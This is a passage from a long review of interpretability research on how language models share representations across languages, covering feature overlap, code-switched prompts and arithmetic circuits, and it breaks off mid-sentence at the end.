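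Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they cannot show one of the ways "small" becomes "large", which is partly that the antonym features change what attention heads attend to. Lindsey and colleagues call this a kind of counterexample to their method. According to a forum post, *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, models of various sizes and designs contain attention heads that turn "hot" into "cold" or "north" into "south". The graphs don't show whether Claude has such heads or whether it uses the same ones in French and Chinese.

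### Overlap on whole paragraphs, and English as the default

To see whether sharing goes beyond a few simple prompts, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each version of a paragraph they recorded the set of features that became active anywhere in it. The overlap between sets $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

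If 1,000 features are active in the English version, 1,000 in the French and 400 in both, the overlap is 400 of the 1,600 distinct features, or 25 percent. As a baseline, the researchers computed the same ratio for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. In the first and last layers, features were highly specific to one language. In the middle layers, translations shared many more features. Wu and Ng found the same pattern with cosine similarity. Names and numbers that appear in both versions probably account for part of the overlap, since a feature counts if it activates even once.

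Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model. The difference was largest for English with Chinese and French with Chinese, which are written in different scripts, so shared spelling probably doesn't explain it. Larger models may therefore be more language-neutral, though two models are too few to establish a trend. The models may also have differed in their training data, and the number of shared features found depends partly on the quality of each model's transcoder.

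English is still Claude's default output, and features for other languages have to override it. The multilingual features for saying "large" often have a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its equivalents in other languages, which depend more on extra features for saying a word in a particular language. The features for an English quotation mark barely promote "large" directly. They mostly suppress other features that would have suppressed the English word in favour of, for example, a Romance one.

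This also suggests that the logit lens shows English in the middle layers because a multilingual feature can connect most strongly to the English word. Lindsey and colleagues therefore take a position close to Wendler's.

### Training with less English, or none

Claude's training data is not public, so studying its circuits can't show how much its shared features depend on training with English text. To measure this, Harrasse and colleagues trained four models, each with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20 and 90 percent of the text, depending on the model, and the other four languages split the rest equally. The researchers trained another model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English.

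For each transcoder feature, the researchers counted the text sequences in which it was active and computed the share $p_l$ that belonged to each language. They measured how mixed the feature was by its entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

A feature that is active only in Arabic scores 0, one that is equally common in two languages scores 0.43, and one that is equally common in all five scores 1. The average score for each layer, weighted by how often the features were active, was low in the early layers, rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the end. All four mixtures gave this curve, as did the model without English, where the average peaked in layers 5 and 6, and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, included for comparison.

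Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared space is "a fundamental architectural property". The model trained without English supports part of this conclusion, because its middle layers mixed languages even though it had neither English nor any other dominant language to pivot through. Results from BLOOM, which was trained on balanced data, had suggested the same, but Harrasse and colleagues could compare models that differed mainly in their training mixture.

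Calling the shared space "architectural" is a stronger claim, because it implies that the network's design produces the space more or less regardless of the data. The researchers' own results count against this. They also trained models with only 4 layers, in which the rise and fall was absent and every layer had a similar score. They take this to mean that a model needs a minimum size. But the small models also learned from different material, children's stories translated into all five languages, so either depth or data could be responsible. The flat curve means only that no layer mixes the languages much more than the others do, so some features may still be shared.

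Another result from Harrasse and colleagues complicates their claim. As the English share of the training text rose, the overlap between features that belong mainly to one language and English features grew from 77 to 84 percent. The non-English languages overlapped with one another by 89 percent, and this overlap also shifted towards English with more English text. The researchers write that the training data partly drives the shared space, with English acting as a "convergence point". Their findings all fit a more modest claim, that a network of this design with enough layers will usually develop shared middle layers when it learns several natural languages, and that the mix of languages in the training text determines which language those layers are closest to.

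The entropy score measures which languages a feature occurs in, not what it responds to, so a feature for full stops would score as high as one for smallness. The attribution graphs are better evidence on meaning. When the model completed prompts such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", clusters of features in the middle layers responded to related content in several languages. Circuits for predicting small grammatical words were much more specific to one language, which agrees with what Schut's group saw in the readouts.

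The graphs also show how the models move from the shared space to a specific language. Late layers contain a few features that are each active on between half and nearly all of the tokens in one language. When the researchers switched off these features for one language and added those for another, the right word in the new language rose sharply in the model's ranking, but usually reached the top only after further changes. The dominant language had fewer such features than the others, as one would expect if the models used it by default.

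Sharing representations in the middle layers doesn't make a model equally good in all its languages. Even the model trained on equal shares of each language did better in English. The researchers further trained copies of it on Arabic, German or Chinese and compared the features before and after. The features that changed most were in the late layers, which convert the shared representation into words of a particular language.

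### Grammar and slang

Most of the evidence so far concerns what words mean. Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether Llama-3-8B and the more multilingual Aya-23-8B also represent grammatical categories, such as number, gender and tense, with the same features across languages. They trained a separate probe on a middle layer for each category in each language, using sentences in Aya's 23 languages with grammatical labels for every word. One probe detected the plural in French, and another detected it in Turkish. They then estimated which autoencoder features each probe relied on and compared the 32 most influential ones across languages.

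For some categories, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. When the researchers removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the probes' average accuracy in Llama fell to 61 percent, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64 percent, so most of the drop came from a few features common to many languages. Different categories shared fewer features, with an average overlap of 13.9 percent. Masculine and singular overlapped by 40.6 percent, presumably because a word like the French "il" ("he") expresses both.

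The autoencoders were trained on mostly English text. They reconstructed other languages well, but were unlikely to learn features that only Finnish or Hebrew needs, which could make grammar look more shared than it is. The probes also don't prove that the model uses these features. To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues set one multilingual feature to a multiple of its highest normal value while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. For many combinations of grammatical category and language, this changed the output as intended, such as from singular to plural or from present to past, and rarely changed other categories. For some combinations, it often failed. The researchers had to tune the strength of the change for each category and language, and too strong a change could leave the model repeating one token indefinitely.

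Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared whole circuits for two grammatical tasks in English and Chinese, in multilingual and monolingual models. They too found evidence that models use the same circuit when the two languages use the same grammatical process.

Shared grammatical features are compatible with the finding that small grammatical words are handled in one language at a time, if languages share the category but not the word that expresses it. A model could have one plural feature for all its languages and still need separate mechanisms to choose between "les" and "die". A shared gender feature can't come from a common meaning, because the same noun is often masculine in one language and feminine in another. It must represent something about how grammar works, so the shared space contains more than concepts in the ordinary sense.

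Slang is a harder case because it depends on culture and changes quickly. In *A Universal Vibe*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) looked in Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT for slang features shared by English, Hebrew and Russian. They chose words with both a literal and a slang sense, such as "fire" in "a big fire in London" and "that movie was straight fire", so that the word alone did not determine the sense. For each language, they ranked about 131,000 features by how much more often each was active on the slang sense than on the literal one, and kept the top 100.

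Only 9 features were in all three lists at one layer and 10 at a deeper one, out of 250 different features at each layer. This is still far more than chance, since shuffling the slang and literal labels 10,000 times gave an average of 0.74 shared features and a maximum of 7. Activating the shared features made the model's writing less formal in all three languages and in six others that had not been used to choose the features, including Japanese, Thai, Amharic and Georgian. So a model can have a small set of features for a concept that works across languages, even when most of the features connected with that concept are specific to one language. The lists may understate the sharing somewhat because the Hebrew data covered only 18 words and the Russian only 15, so some features that seem specific to a language could instead be specific to those words.

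### Parameters that every language needs

Another way to look for shared machinery is to remove parts of a model and see which languages the model then handles worse. Chen, Zhao and colleagues did this in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025), using 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and text in English, Chinese, French, German, Thai and Swahili. They removed neurons, which they define as single rows or columns of the model's parameter matrices. They count a neuron as related to a language if removing it changes the output by more than a set amount on every test sentence in that language, and as shared if this holds for all six languages.

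Shared neurons made up roughly 0.3 percent of each model. The neurons that a given language needed but that were not shared by all six, which the researchers call exclusive, made up about as much again. Removing either group did serious damage, while removing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. To compare the groups, Chen and colleagues used perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next token. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

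$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i)\Big)$$

They then divided the rise in perplexity per shared neuron by the rise per exclusive neuron. In older models, such as LLaMA-1 and the Qwen1.5 series, the two groups were about equally important. In the newer Qwen2.5 series, removing shared neurons often raised perplexity several orders of magnitude more per neuron than removing exclusive ones. Within a series, newer models that did better on multilingual tests also had more shared neurons relative to exclusive ones. Chen and colleagues infer that the shared neurons have come to support abstract thought that is not tied to any particular language.

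The finding that all six languages depend on the same small set of parameters seems solid, but the way the researchers selected those parameters makes it unlikely that they carry out abstract thought. The researchers kept only neurons that mattered for every sentence. This would exclude a neuron that helps with reasoning about cause and effect, or with adding numbers, because it would matter only for some sentences. The remaining neurons are those the model needs whatever the text is about. They might, for example, keep hidden states at a workable scale or maintain the large component that all states at a layer share. Damaging neurons with such general functions would also ruin the model's performance in every language.

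Perplexity rises whenever prediction gets worse, so it can't be used to distinguish the two. Chen and colleagues measured it on general web text and did not check whether removing shared neurons harms reasoning more than, say, spelling. Perplexity is also the exponential of the average loss, which exaggerates the difference between groups of neurons. If removing one group raises the loss from 3 to 6 and removing the other raises it from 3 to 12, the second increase is three times the first when measured in loss, but more than 400 times the first when measured in perplexity.

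The label "exclusive" is also misleading. The researchers' formula counts a neuron that matters in five of the six languages as exclusive to each of those five, rather than as shared. Some supposedly language-specific neurons may therefore serve nearly all the languages.

In a second experiment, which bears more directly on thought, Chen and colleagues further trained selected neurons in three Llama models on ordinary documents, then tested the models on school mathematics problems in five languages other than English. Training the exclusive neurons raised scores by an average of 4.2 points in the smallest model, 3.6 in the middle one and 4.0 in the largest. Training the shared neurons raised them by 3.1 points in the smallest and 5.7 in the middle one. Training random neurons changed scores by at most one point. Gains on a test of factual knowledge were much smaller, which the researchers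 take as a sign that the training improved thinking rather than recall.

If the shared neurons handled abstract thought and the exclusive ones handled the particulars of each language, we would expect the shared neurons to matter more for mathematics. In the smallest model, they mattered less. For the largest, the researchers explain that the shared neurons were already well trained and had little left to gain. They may be right, but their explanation is largely untested, because they have separate rules for models with few, some and many signs of language-neutral neurons, and only one model to test each rule.

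### Making features look more alike

If features that look alike across languages are interchangeable, making them look more alike should make them easier to swap. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested this prediction in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*. They had five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters solve 250 school mathematics problems step by step in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202.

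They trained two autoencoders on the hidden states from each of 78 layers across the five models. One was an ordinary autoencoder that described each state with 128 active features. The other was also trained to give similar features to any two states from the same problem, whatever the language. Neither autoencoder changed the models themselves.

The swap test works on single features. Take the state at some point in the German solution and the state at the matching point in the Chinese one, and find the features that are active in both. Give those features their Chinese strengths, leave everything else German, and let the model continue. With $P$ for its original next-token probabilities and $P'$ for those after the swap, the disruption is

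$$D = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{P'(t)}$$

This is zero if the swap changes nothing. Because swapping more features tends to cause more disruption, Bogdanov and Huang divided the average disruption by the average number of features swapped.

The additional training goal worked as intended, making the features more similar across languages at nearly every layer, measured by centred kernel alignment. But the features became more interchangeable at only 39 of the 78 layers.

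| Model | Shared features, ordinary autoencoder | Shared features, with the similarity goal | Layers where swaps became less disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 16–67% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 24–69% | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 1–17% | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 9–39% | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 85–94% | 0 of 16 |

Llama had the largest gain in similarity of the five models, but at its layer 17 each swapped feature became more than three times as disruptive. Some of its apparent successes also depend on dividing the total disruption by the number of features swapped. At layer 26, the similarity goal raised that number from about 5 to about 20, so disruption per feature fell even though the total stayed the same. In the Qwen models the total usually fell too, so their new features seem to capture something the languages have in common.

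Gemma looks like the most language-neutral of the five models, with around 90 percent of its active features shared, but many of the shared features at the one layer Bogdanov and Huang checked evidently have little to do with the problem at hand. At that layer, feature strengths taken from a different problem disrupted the ordinary autoencoder's output slightly less than strengths from the same problem in another language. In the other models too, the most consistently shared features were mostly about the form of a solution, not the reasoning that the study's title refers to. They became active on the full stop after the answer, or on the word that introduces it, such as "is", "ist" or "es".

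In their same-language control, Bogdanov and Huang replaced a solution's features with its own, which by definition changes nothing. They did not swap features between two differently worded English solutions to the same problem, so some of the disruption between German and Chinese may come from wording rather than language. The conclusions about Llama and Phi are also fragile, because rescaling the states before the swap reversed the result, in one direction or the other, at three of the four layers they rechecked in these models.

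The measured share of common features depends partly on the autoencoder. In the first layer of Phi, two languages shared 1.3 percent of their active features with the ordinary autoencoder and 17.6 percent with the one that had the similarity goal, for the same states. Bogdanov and Huang read the low figures for Llama as a sign that it processes languages largely separately at those depths. But autoencoders readily merge a concept and a language into one feature, so the low figures could equally come from the autoencoder. In other Llama models, whole states and single grammatical features do carry over from one language to another.

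## How models handle prompts that mix languages

Bilingual people often use two languages in the same sentence, which linguists call code-switching. Most experiments on multilingual models use single-language prompts or translation tasks. An ordinary question that mixes two languages tests something different, because the model has to combine words from both to understand it.

One language usually supplies the grammar of a mixed sentence, including the word order and the small grammatical words, while the other contributes inserted words. The first is the frame language, which the linguist Carol Myers-Scotton called the matrix language. Any two languages therefore give four versions of a question. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, give an example in English and Korean:

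| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| English | Who wrote Pride and Prejudice? |
| English frame, Korean words | Who wrote 오만과 편견? |
| Korean frame, English words | 누가 Pride and Prejudice를 썼나요? |
| Korean | 누가 오만과 편견을 썼나요? |

When the question is in Korean but the title is in English, the verb 썼나요 ("wrote") comes last, and the ending 를 marks the title as the object. A fully language-neutral model would answer all four versions equally well, regardless of the language of the title or the rest of the question.

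Real models fall short of this, and the pattern of their scores can help show why. If a model's only weakness is that it recognises Korean words less reliably than English ones, its scores on mixed questions should lie between its scores on the all-Korean and all-English versions. The same is true if the model works by translating into English internally, since a Korean question with some English words leaves it less to translate. But if a model had separate machinery for each language, it should score lower on mixed questions than on questions in either language alone, because neither part could process the whole sentence.

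### Foreign nouns in English, and English nouns elsewhere

Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Mix*, tested eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on mixed-language versions of three benchmarks. Belebele asks questions about a passage, MMLU tests knowledge of school and university subjects, and XNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to replace nouns in each sentence with gaps, then fill the gaps with words from the sentence's translation. The inserted words could not break the grammar of the surrounding language.

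Putting Arabic, German, French or Chinese nouns into English text lowered accuracy in every model, while putting English nouns into text in those languages usually raised it. The English nouns raised accuracy in 24 of the 32 combinations of model and language, left it unchanged in seven and lowered it by one point in the other. The table gives some of the scores, in percent, averaged over the three benchmarks.

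| Model and other language | English | English with foreign nouns | Other language with English nouns | Other language alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Arabic | 57 | 47 | 48 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arabic | 59 | 48 | 44 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Arabic | 70 | 66 | 66 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, French | 70 | 67 | 68 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, French | 69 | 65 | 68 | 68 |

The Arabic scores for the mixed versions fall between those for the pure versions, as expected if the models were simply worse at Arabic words. The French scores for the two largest models do not fit this explanation. Qwen 2.5 72B scored almost as well in French as in English, but it lost four points when French nouns appeared in English text. Its French was evidently good enough, so the mixing itself probably caused some of the drop. Errors Claude made when inserting the nouns are a less likely cause, because Claude also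 put the English nouns into the French text, and those did not lower the scores.

Mohamed and colleagues expected ungrammatical mixing to cause larger losses than grammatical mixing, but the losses were about the same when they replaced about 20 percent of the words at random, ignoring grammar. This suggests that models don't depend much on language switches occurring where a bilingual speaker would make them. However, many of the randomly chosen words carry little meaning, so the random version may have been easier in other respects. Adding more languages did not consistently increase the losses. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 70B scored 77 percent in English, 72 percent with a mixture of Arabic and Chinese nouns, 70 percent with French and German nouns, and 70 percent with nouns from all four languages.

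One of the two remedies the researchers tried was to tell the model in advance that the text mixed English with another language. Qwen 2.5 72B then scored 70 to 72 percent, slightly above its score on plain English, while Llama 3.1 70B fell from 67 to 50 percent on English with Chinese nouns. These opposite effects probably reflect how each model responds to instructions more than how it represents mixed text.

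The other remedy was to train Llama 3.1 8B on about 14,600 examples that gave it the same sentence in English and another language and required it to write a version mixing the two. Its scores on the mixed-language benchmarks, which had fallen by up to 11 points, rose by 3 to 4. The model had practised writing mixed text, not answering questions about it, so unfamiliarity with such text probably caused at least part of the original loss. Such brief training would be less likely to help if the model processed each language separately.

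### Newer models and more natural mixing

Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, tested 11 mostly newer models on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers and no answer options. GPT-5.2 mixed each question with 12 other languages in four ways: replacing words at random, switching wherever it seemed natural, keeping the English grammar, and keeping the other language's grammar.

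The models' scores fell by about 11 percent on average. GPT-4.1 dropped from 40.1 to 36.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B from 28.3 to 22.2, while the small Qwen3 4B stayed at 8.4. Qwen3 4B's stable score is little evidence of robustness, because the score was already so low that it had little room to fall.

Winata and colleagues also had native speakers rate how natural 100 questions per language sounded. Questions with a non-English frame averaged 3.9 out of 5, and those with an English frame averaged 3.0. The models tended to do slightly worse on the more natural questions, with an average score of 14.4 on the non-English frame compared with 14.9 on the English frame, but three of the 11 models showed the reverse.

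The researchers also report that models performed better on questions that switched language more often. In several languages, however, the questions with an English frame contained the most switches, so the effect of switching is hard to separate from the effect of the frame. Writing Hindi, Urdu, Bengali and Marathi in Latin letters, as people often do when they mix them with English, had no consistent effect on accuracy.

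### One set of questions in all four versions

Winata's group did not test questions written entirely in the other language, so their results can't show whether mixing is worse than using that language throughout. Park and colleagues added full translations, made by the model Qwen3-235B. They used 955 of the English questions and Winata's mixed versions of them in nine languages: Bengali, Chinese, French, Hindi, Korean, Marathi, Spanish, Urdu and Toba Batak, which is spoken in Sumatra. Ten open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters had to give short answers in English.

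Each answer received an F1 score, which measures how many words it has in common with the correct answer. If $p$ is the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer and $r$ is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

Answering "Austen" instead of "Jane Austen" gives $p = 1$ and $r = 1/2$, for a score of 0.67, or 67 on the scale from 0 to 100 used here:

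| Model | English | English frame | Other frame | Other language alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 9.3 | 7.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.2 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.1 | 11.9 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.6 | 13.3 | 10.4 | 11.8 |
| Mean of all ten models | 14.8 | 11.3 | 8.7 | 6.7 |

On average, scores fall steadily from English prompts to mixed prompts to prompts in the other language. This pattern fits neither a fully language-neutral model nor one with fully separate machinery for each language. Three commercial models, tested on all four kinds of mixing together, also scored highest in English and lowest in the other languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 28.4 in English, 20.8 on mixed questions and 9.3 in the other languages, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 19.6, 17.7 and 16.1.

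The three Qwen models in the table are exceptions. They did worse on questions with English words in another language's frame than on questions with no English, as partly separate processing would predict. But the differences are only 0.6 to 1.4 points, which could be due to chance with 80 mixed questions per language for each frame. The models may also have understood the question but answered in the wrong language. *LinguaMap* (2026) applied the logit lens to mixed prompts and found that they disrupt the late layers' control over the output language, especially in Qwen.

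The effect of the frame is much larger here than in Winata's results, 2.6 points compared with 0.5. The mixed questions come from the same dataset, but the two studies used different models and scoring methods. Winata's group had another model judge the answers, which can accept a name that is spelled unusually or written in another script. Park's group scored by word overlap, which gives such an answer no credit. Some of the loss that Park's group attributes to the frame may therefore come from how the models wrote their answers.

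### Other reasons for the losses

In all these comparisons, a language model wrote the mixed text. *Code-Switching Information Retrieval* (2026) explains that having people rewrite whole benchmarks is infeasible. It found that mixed queries also harm search. In its most extreme case, one English-centred search model's ranking score fell from 60 to 26 when the text mixed English with Japanese. But synthetic mixtures can be very odd. Native speakers gave Winata's French questions with an English frame an average of 1.1 out of 5 for naturalness. A model that fails on such sentences might cope with the mixtures that bilingual people write.

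Translation errors are another problem, especially for languages with little text to train on. The Toba Batak mixtures scored no more than 2.7 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their translator sometimes restructured longer questions. Errors in the full translations would lower models' scores on questions written entirely in the other language, making the mixed questions look better by comparison. With better translations, more models might do worse on a mixture than on either language alone.

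The questions also favour English. People wrote them in English, the answers had to be in English, and models probably learned many of the facts from English text. An English title in a Korean question may help just because it matches the wording in which the model learned the fact. Park and colleagues tested whether English is essential by repeating the experiment in four models with Spanish in its place, including Spanish answers. The average scores were 12.9 in Spanish, 9.5 with a Spanish frame and 7.0 with another frame, so a different language can have the same advantage.

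This result counts against the idea that English has a unique role in these models. It doesn't show whether the advantage comes from the frame, because the answers were again in the favoured language. A better test would use questions that Korean speakers wrote about Korean subjects, have bilingual people mix the languages, and accept answers in either language.

### Which version the hidden state resembles

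Accuracy alone can't show what happens inside the model, so Park and colleagues also compared hidden states. At each layer $\ell$ they averaged the states of a question's tokens to get a single vector $r_\ell(q)$. They then calculated how much closer the mixed question $q_m$ was to its English version $q_e$ than to the version in the other language, $q_o$:

$$\text{AB}_\ell = \frac{\cos\big(r_\ell(q_m), r_\ell(q_e)\big) - \cos\big(r_\ell(q_m), r_\ell(q_o)\big)}{1-\mu_\ell}$$

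This quantity, called anchor bias, is positive if the mixed question is closer to the English version and negative if it is closer to the version in the other language. The term $\mu_\ell$, the average cosine similarity between unrelated English questions, corrects for the component that all states share.

The anchor bias would be zero in a fully language-neutral layer, where all three versions would have the same state, but also if the mixed question lay halfway between two very different states. A large value does not mean that the versions are far apart, because the denominator can be tiny. With each model's average $\mu$, a difference of 0.01 between the two cosines gives a bias of 0.05 in Aya-Expanse-8B and 0.48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The sign can be compared across models, but the size is hard to interpret.

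The average bias over the upper half of the layers was +0.25 with an English frame and -0.32 with a frame in another language, and the signs were the same in all ten models. Park and colleagues conclude that a mixed question moves towards the language that supplies its grammar. However, 59 percent of the tokens in questions with an English frame were English, compared with 40 percent in the others. Since $r_\ell(q)$ averages over tokens, more English tokens would bring it closer to English even if grammar had no effect.

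With questions whose language-specific tokens were 45 to 55 percent English, the difference in bias between the two frames fell from 1.30 to 0.38 in Aya-Expanse-8B and from 1.74 to 0.55 in Qwen3.5-9B. It fell by about 70 percent in both models, but some effect of the frame remained.

Another experiment separated the language of the words from their order. The researchers rearranged English questions into Korean-like order and Korean questions into English-like order, without translating anything. The average results for three models, on a scale from 1 for English to -1 for Korean, were:

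| Version | Anchor bias |
|---|---|
| English | 1.00 |
| English words in Korean-like order | 0.65 |
| English frame with Korean words | 0.14 |
| Korean frame with English words | -0.63 |
| Korean words in English-like order | -0.88 |
| Korean | -1.00 |

Changing the order reduced the bias but never reversed it, so the language of the words determines the bias's direction and the frame changes its size. Part of the effect of order may come from ungrammaticality, since an English sentence in Korean order would probably put the model in an unusual state anyway. The pattern also varies by language. Averaged over the models, and with either frame, Hindi and Toba Batak mixtures were closer to English, while Bengali and Marathi mixtures were closer to the other language.

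These findings are compatible with shared middle layers. The difference between the frames was small in the early layers and largest in the last 30 percent of layers, where models turn shared representations back into a particular language. Models and frames with a more positive bias tended to lose fewer points on the questions, with a correlation of 0.49. But an English frame both raises the bias and provides more English words, so the correlation doesn't show that a state's position causes the loss.

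Park and colleagues also examined three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Mixed-language questions used experts in proportions closer to those for the version in the frame's language, whether or not that language was English. All the similarities were high, at 0.84 or more, where 1 means identical proportions. These models therefore do not have a separate set of experts for each language, although small differences in which experts are active could still matter.

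### Moving a mixed question towards English

If moving away from English harms the answer, moving the states back should improve it. Park and colleagues tested this with a correction called CANVAS. It first sorts the question's tokens by language and runs the model on the question once. At each of the last 30 percent of layers, it averages the states of the English tokens to get a vector $c_\ell$. It then runs the model again and moves the state $h_{\ell,t}$ of each non-English token towards that average:

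$$h_{\ell,t} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h_{\ell,t} + \alpha\,c_\ell$$

The strength $\alpha$ depends on a score $\gamma$, which is lower when the question as a whole leans away from English. The rule is $\alpha = 0.45 - 1.5\gamma$, kept between 0.05 and 0.75. A question with $\gamma = -0.1$ would have a strength of 0.60, so each Korean token would keep 40 percent of its own state.

The correction raised the average score of 13 models on mixed questions from 8.8 to 9.6, while moving the states in a random direction raised it only to 8.9. Questions with a non-English frame generally gained the most, up to 3.6 points in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. To test whether the correction only encouraged the model to answer in English, the researchers also required Korean or Spanish answers from Qwen3.5-9B. The gains were 0.4 and 0.5 points, about the same as with English answers.

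The states' position therefore seems to have some effect on the answers, but correcting it recovers only a small part of the loss. The correction is also crude, because it moves all the Korean tokens towards the same average of the English ones, which must erase much of what distinguishes one Korean word from another. It can still help, which suggests that the model has already used most of the information in those tokens by the last layers.

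In *Gradual Code-Switching as Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Representational Alignment for LLMs*, Yoo, Jin and colleagues (2025) changed the prompt without directly modifying the model's internal states. They gave the model five examples in which a question appears first in another language, then with about 25, 50 and 75 percent English, and finally all in English. The model had to rewrite a new question in the same way, think in English and answer in the original language. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-32B on a multilingual version of MMLU, in percent.

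| Method | French, Korean and Yoruba (in the examples) | Swahili and Telugu (not in the examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in English | 70.8 | 41.2 |
| Examples in the other language | 72.0 | 38.7 |
| Translate into English, then answer | 74.5 | 42.0 |
| Gradual change, from English to the other language | 75.0 | 45.2 |
| Gradual change, from the other language to English | 76.8 | 46.0 |

The gradual change to English did better than direct translation in every language, and the other three models tested gave similar results. Using fewer intermediate steps, going from 0 to 50 to 100 percent English, did worse, with 75.1 percent in the first group of languages. The examples also matter, because with only the instruction to translate gradually, the model often wrote two sentences entirely in Korean and then three entirely in English.

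Yoo and colleagues attribute the gains to better alignment between the languages inside the model, and a plot of the hidden states shows the Korean questions moving towards their English versions. A simpler explanation is that rewriting a question in small steps produces a better translation, so the model answers a clearer English question. Either way, Qwen3 benefits from writing out an English version, which would be unnecessary if its internal states were already the same for every language. This benefit is not evidence that the model translates into English internally without being asked.

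### Switching languages unprompted

Models also mix languages on their own, especially when they write out their reasoning. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, found that QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages on 77 percent of mathematics problems in Chinese but on fewer than 1 percent of the same problems in English. When they blocked English words, accuracy on the Chinese problems fell by 5.6 points, which may be partly because this blocked technical terms the model knows mainly in English. Accuracy rose on questions from Chinese college entrance exams, however, so English is not always the better language for the model to reason in. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, compared 15 models and found that mixed reasoning was usually mostly in English, but often mostly in Chinese when the prompt was in Arabic, Hindi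 or Thai. Models also switch languages by accident. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SASFT*, found that a feature specific to Chinese becomes stronger just before a model accidentally switches to Chinese, and that subtracting the feature from the last layer makes these switches rarer. This is consistent with models representing the output language partly separately from the content. But written reasoning is also output, and the late layers determine its language, so a solution written in English could come from language-neutral middle layers.

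## The same sum in digits, number words and other scripts

Adding 36 and 59 gives 95 in every language. A sum has one correct answer that a program can check, and researchers can write out thousands of sums by rule, without the translation errors that complicated the mixed-language questions. If a model solves a sum in one form and fails it in another, the difference must come from the form. One sum can look like this:

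| Form | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 36 + 59 | 95 |
| English words | thirty-six plus fifty-nine | ninety-five |
| Spanish words | treinta y seis más cincuenta y nueve | noventa y cinco |
| Devanagari digits | ३६ + ५९ | ९५ |

In each case the model has to read two numbers, add them and write the result. Llama 3 reads "36" as a single token, because its vocabulary has a token for every whole number from 0 to 999. With number words, it first has to combine "thirty" and "six". Devanagari digits use the same place-value system as ordinary digits, so only the symbols change.

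If a model adds in a language-neutral way, digits, number words and other scripts would differ only in how it reads the numbers and writes the result. If it handles each form entirely separately, it would have to learn addition again for each one. It could also use a pivot, converting the numbers into one form before adding, and that form could be digits instead of English words. A wrong answer alone doesn't distinguish these accounts, because the model could have misread a number, added wrongly or written the result incorrectly.

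### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku. To learn what each feature responds to, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, rather than column by column. On the approximate path, features for adding something near 57 help activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates one for a sum near 92. On the last-digit path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

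The last-digit feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and Claude also uses it in texts without a plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where an observation had started at minute 6 and should end at minute 45, because earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It was also active in a table of steadily rising costs and in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where the year is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998.

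Claude can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9" by default. Other features indicate that a multiplication follows, and later layers use the 9 in that multiplication, so Claude writes 27.

The same mechanism for adding is therefore used in many kinds of text, as we would expect if calculation is separate from reading and writing. But these examples all use ordinary digits, so they don't show that the same features add "treinta y seis" to "cincuenta y nueve". Other models may also add differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) mentions a rival account, in which models represent numbers on a helix and add them by rotation, like the hand of a clock, and notes that researchers still lack a unified explanation.

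### Similar patterns without usable digits

Other models represent last digits too, though not always in a form they can use. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, examined the vectors that models look up for the numbers 0 to 999. They measured how strongly these vectors repeat at each period with a Fourier transform:

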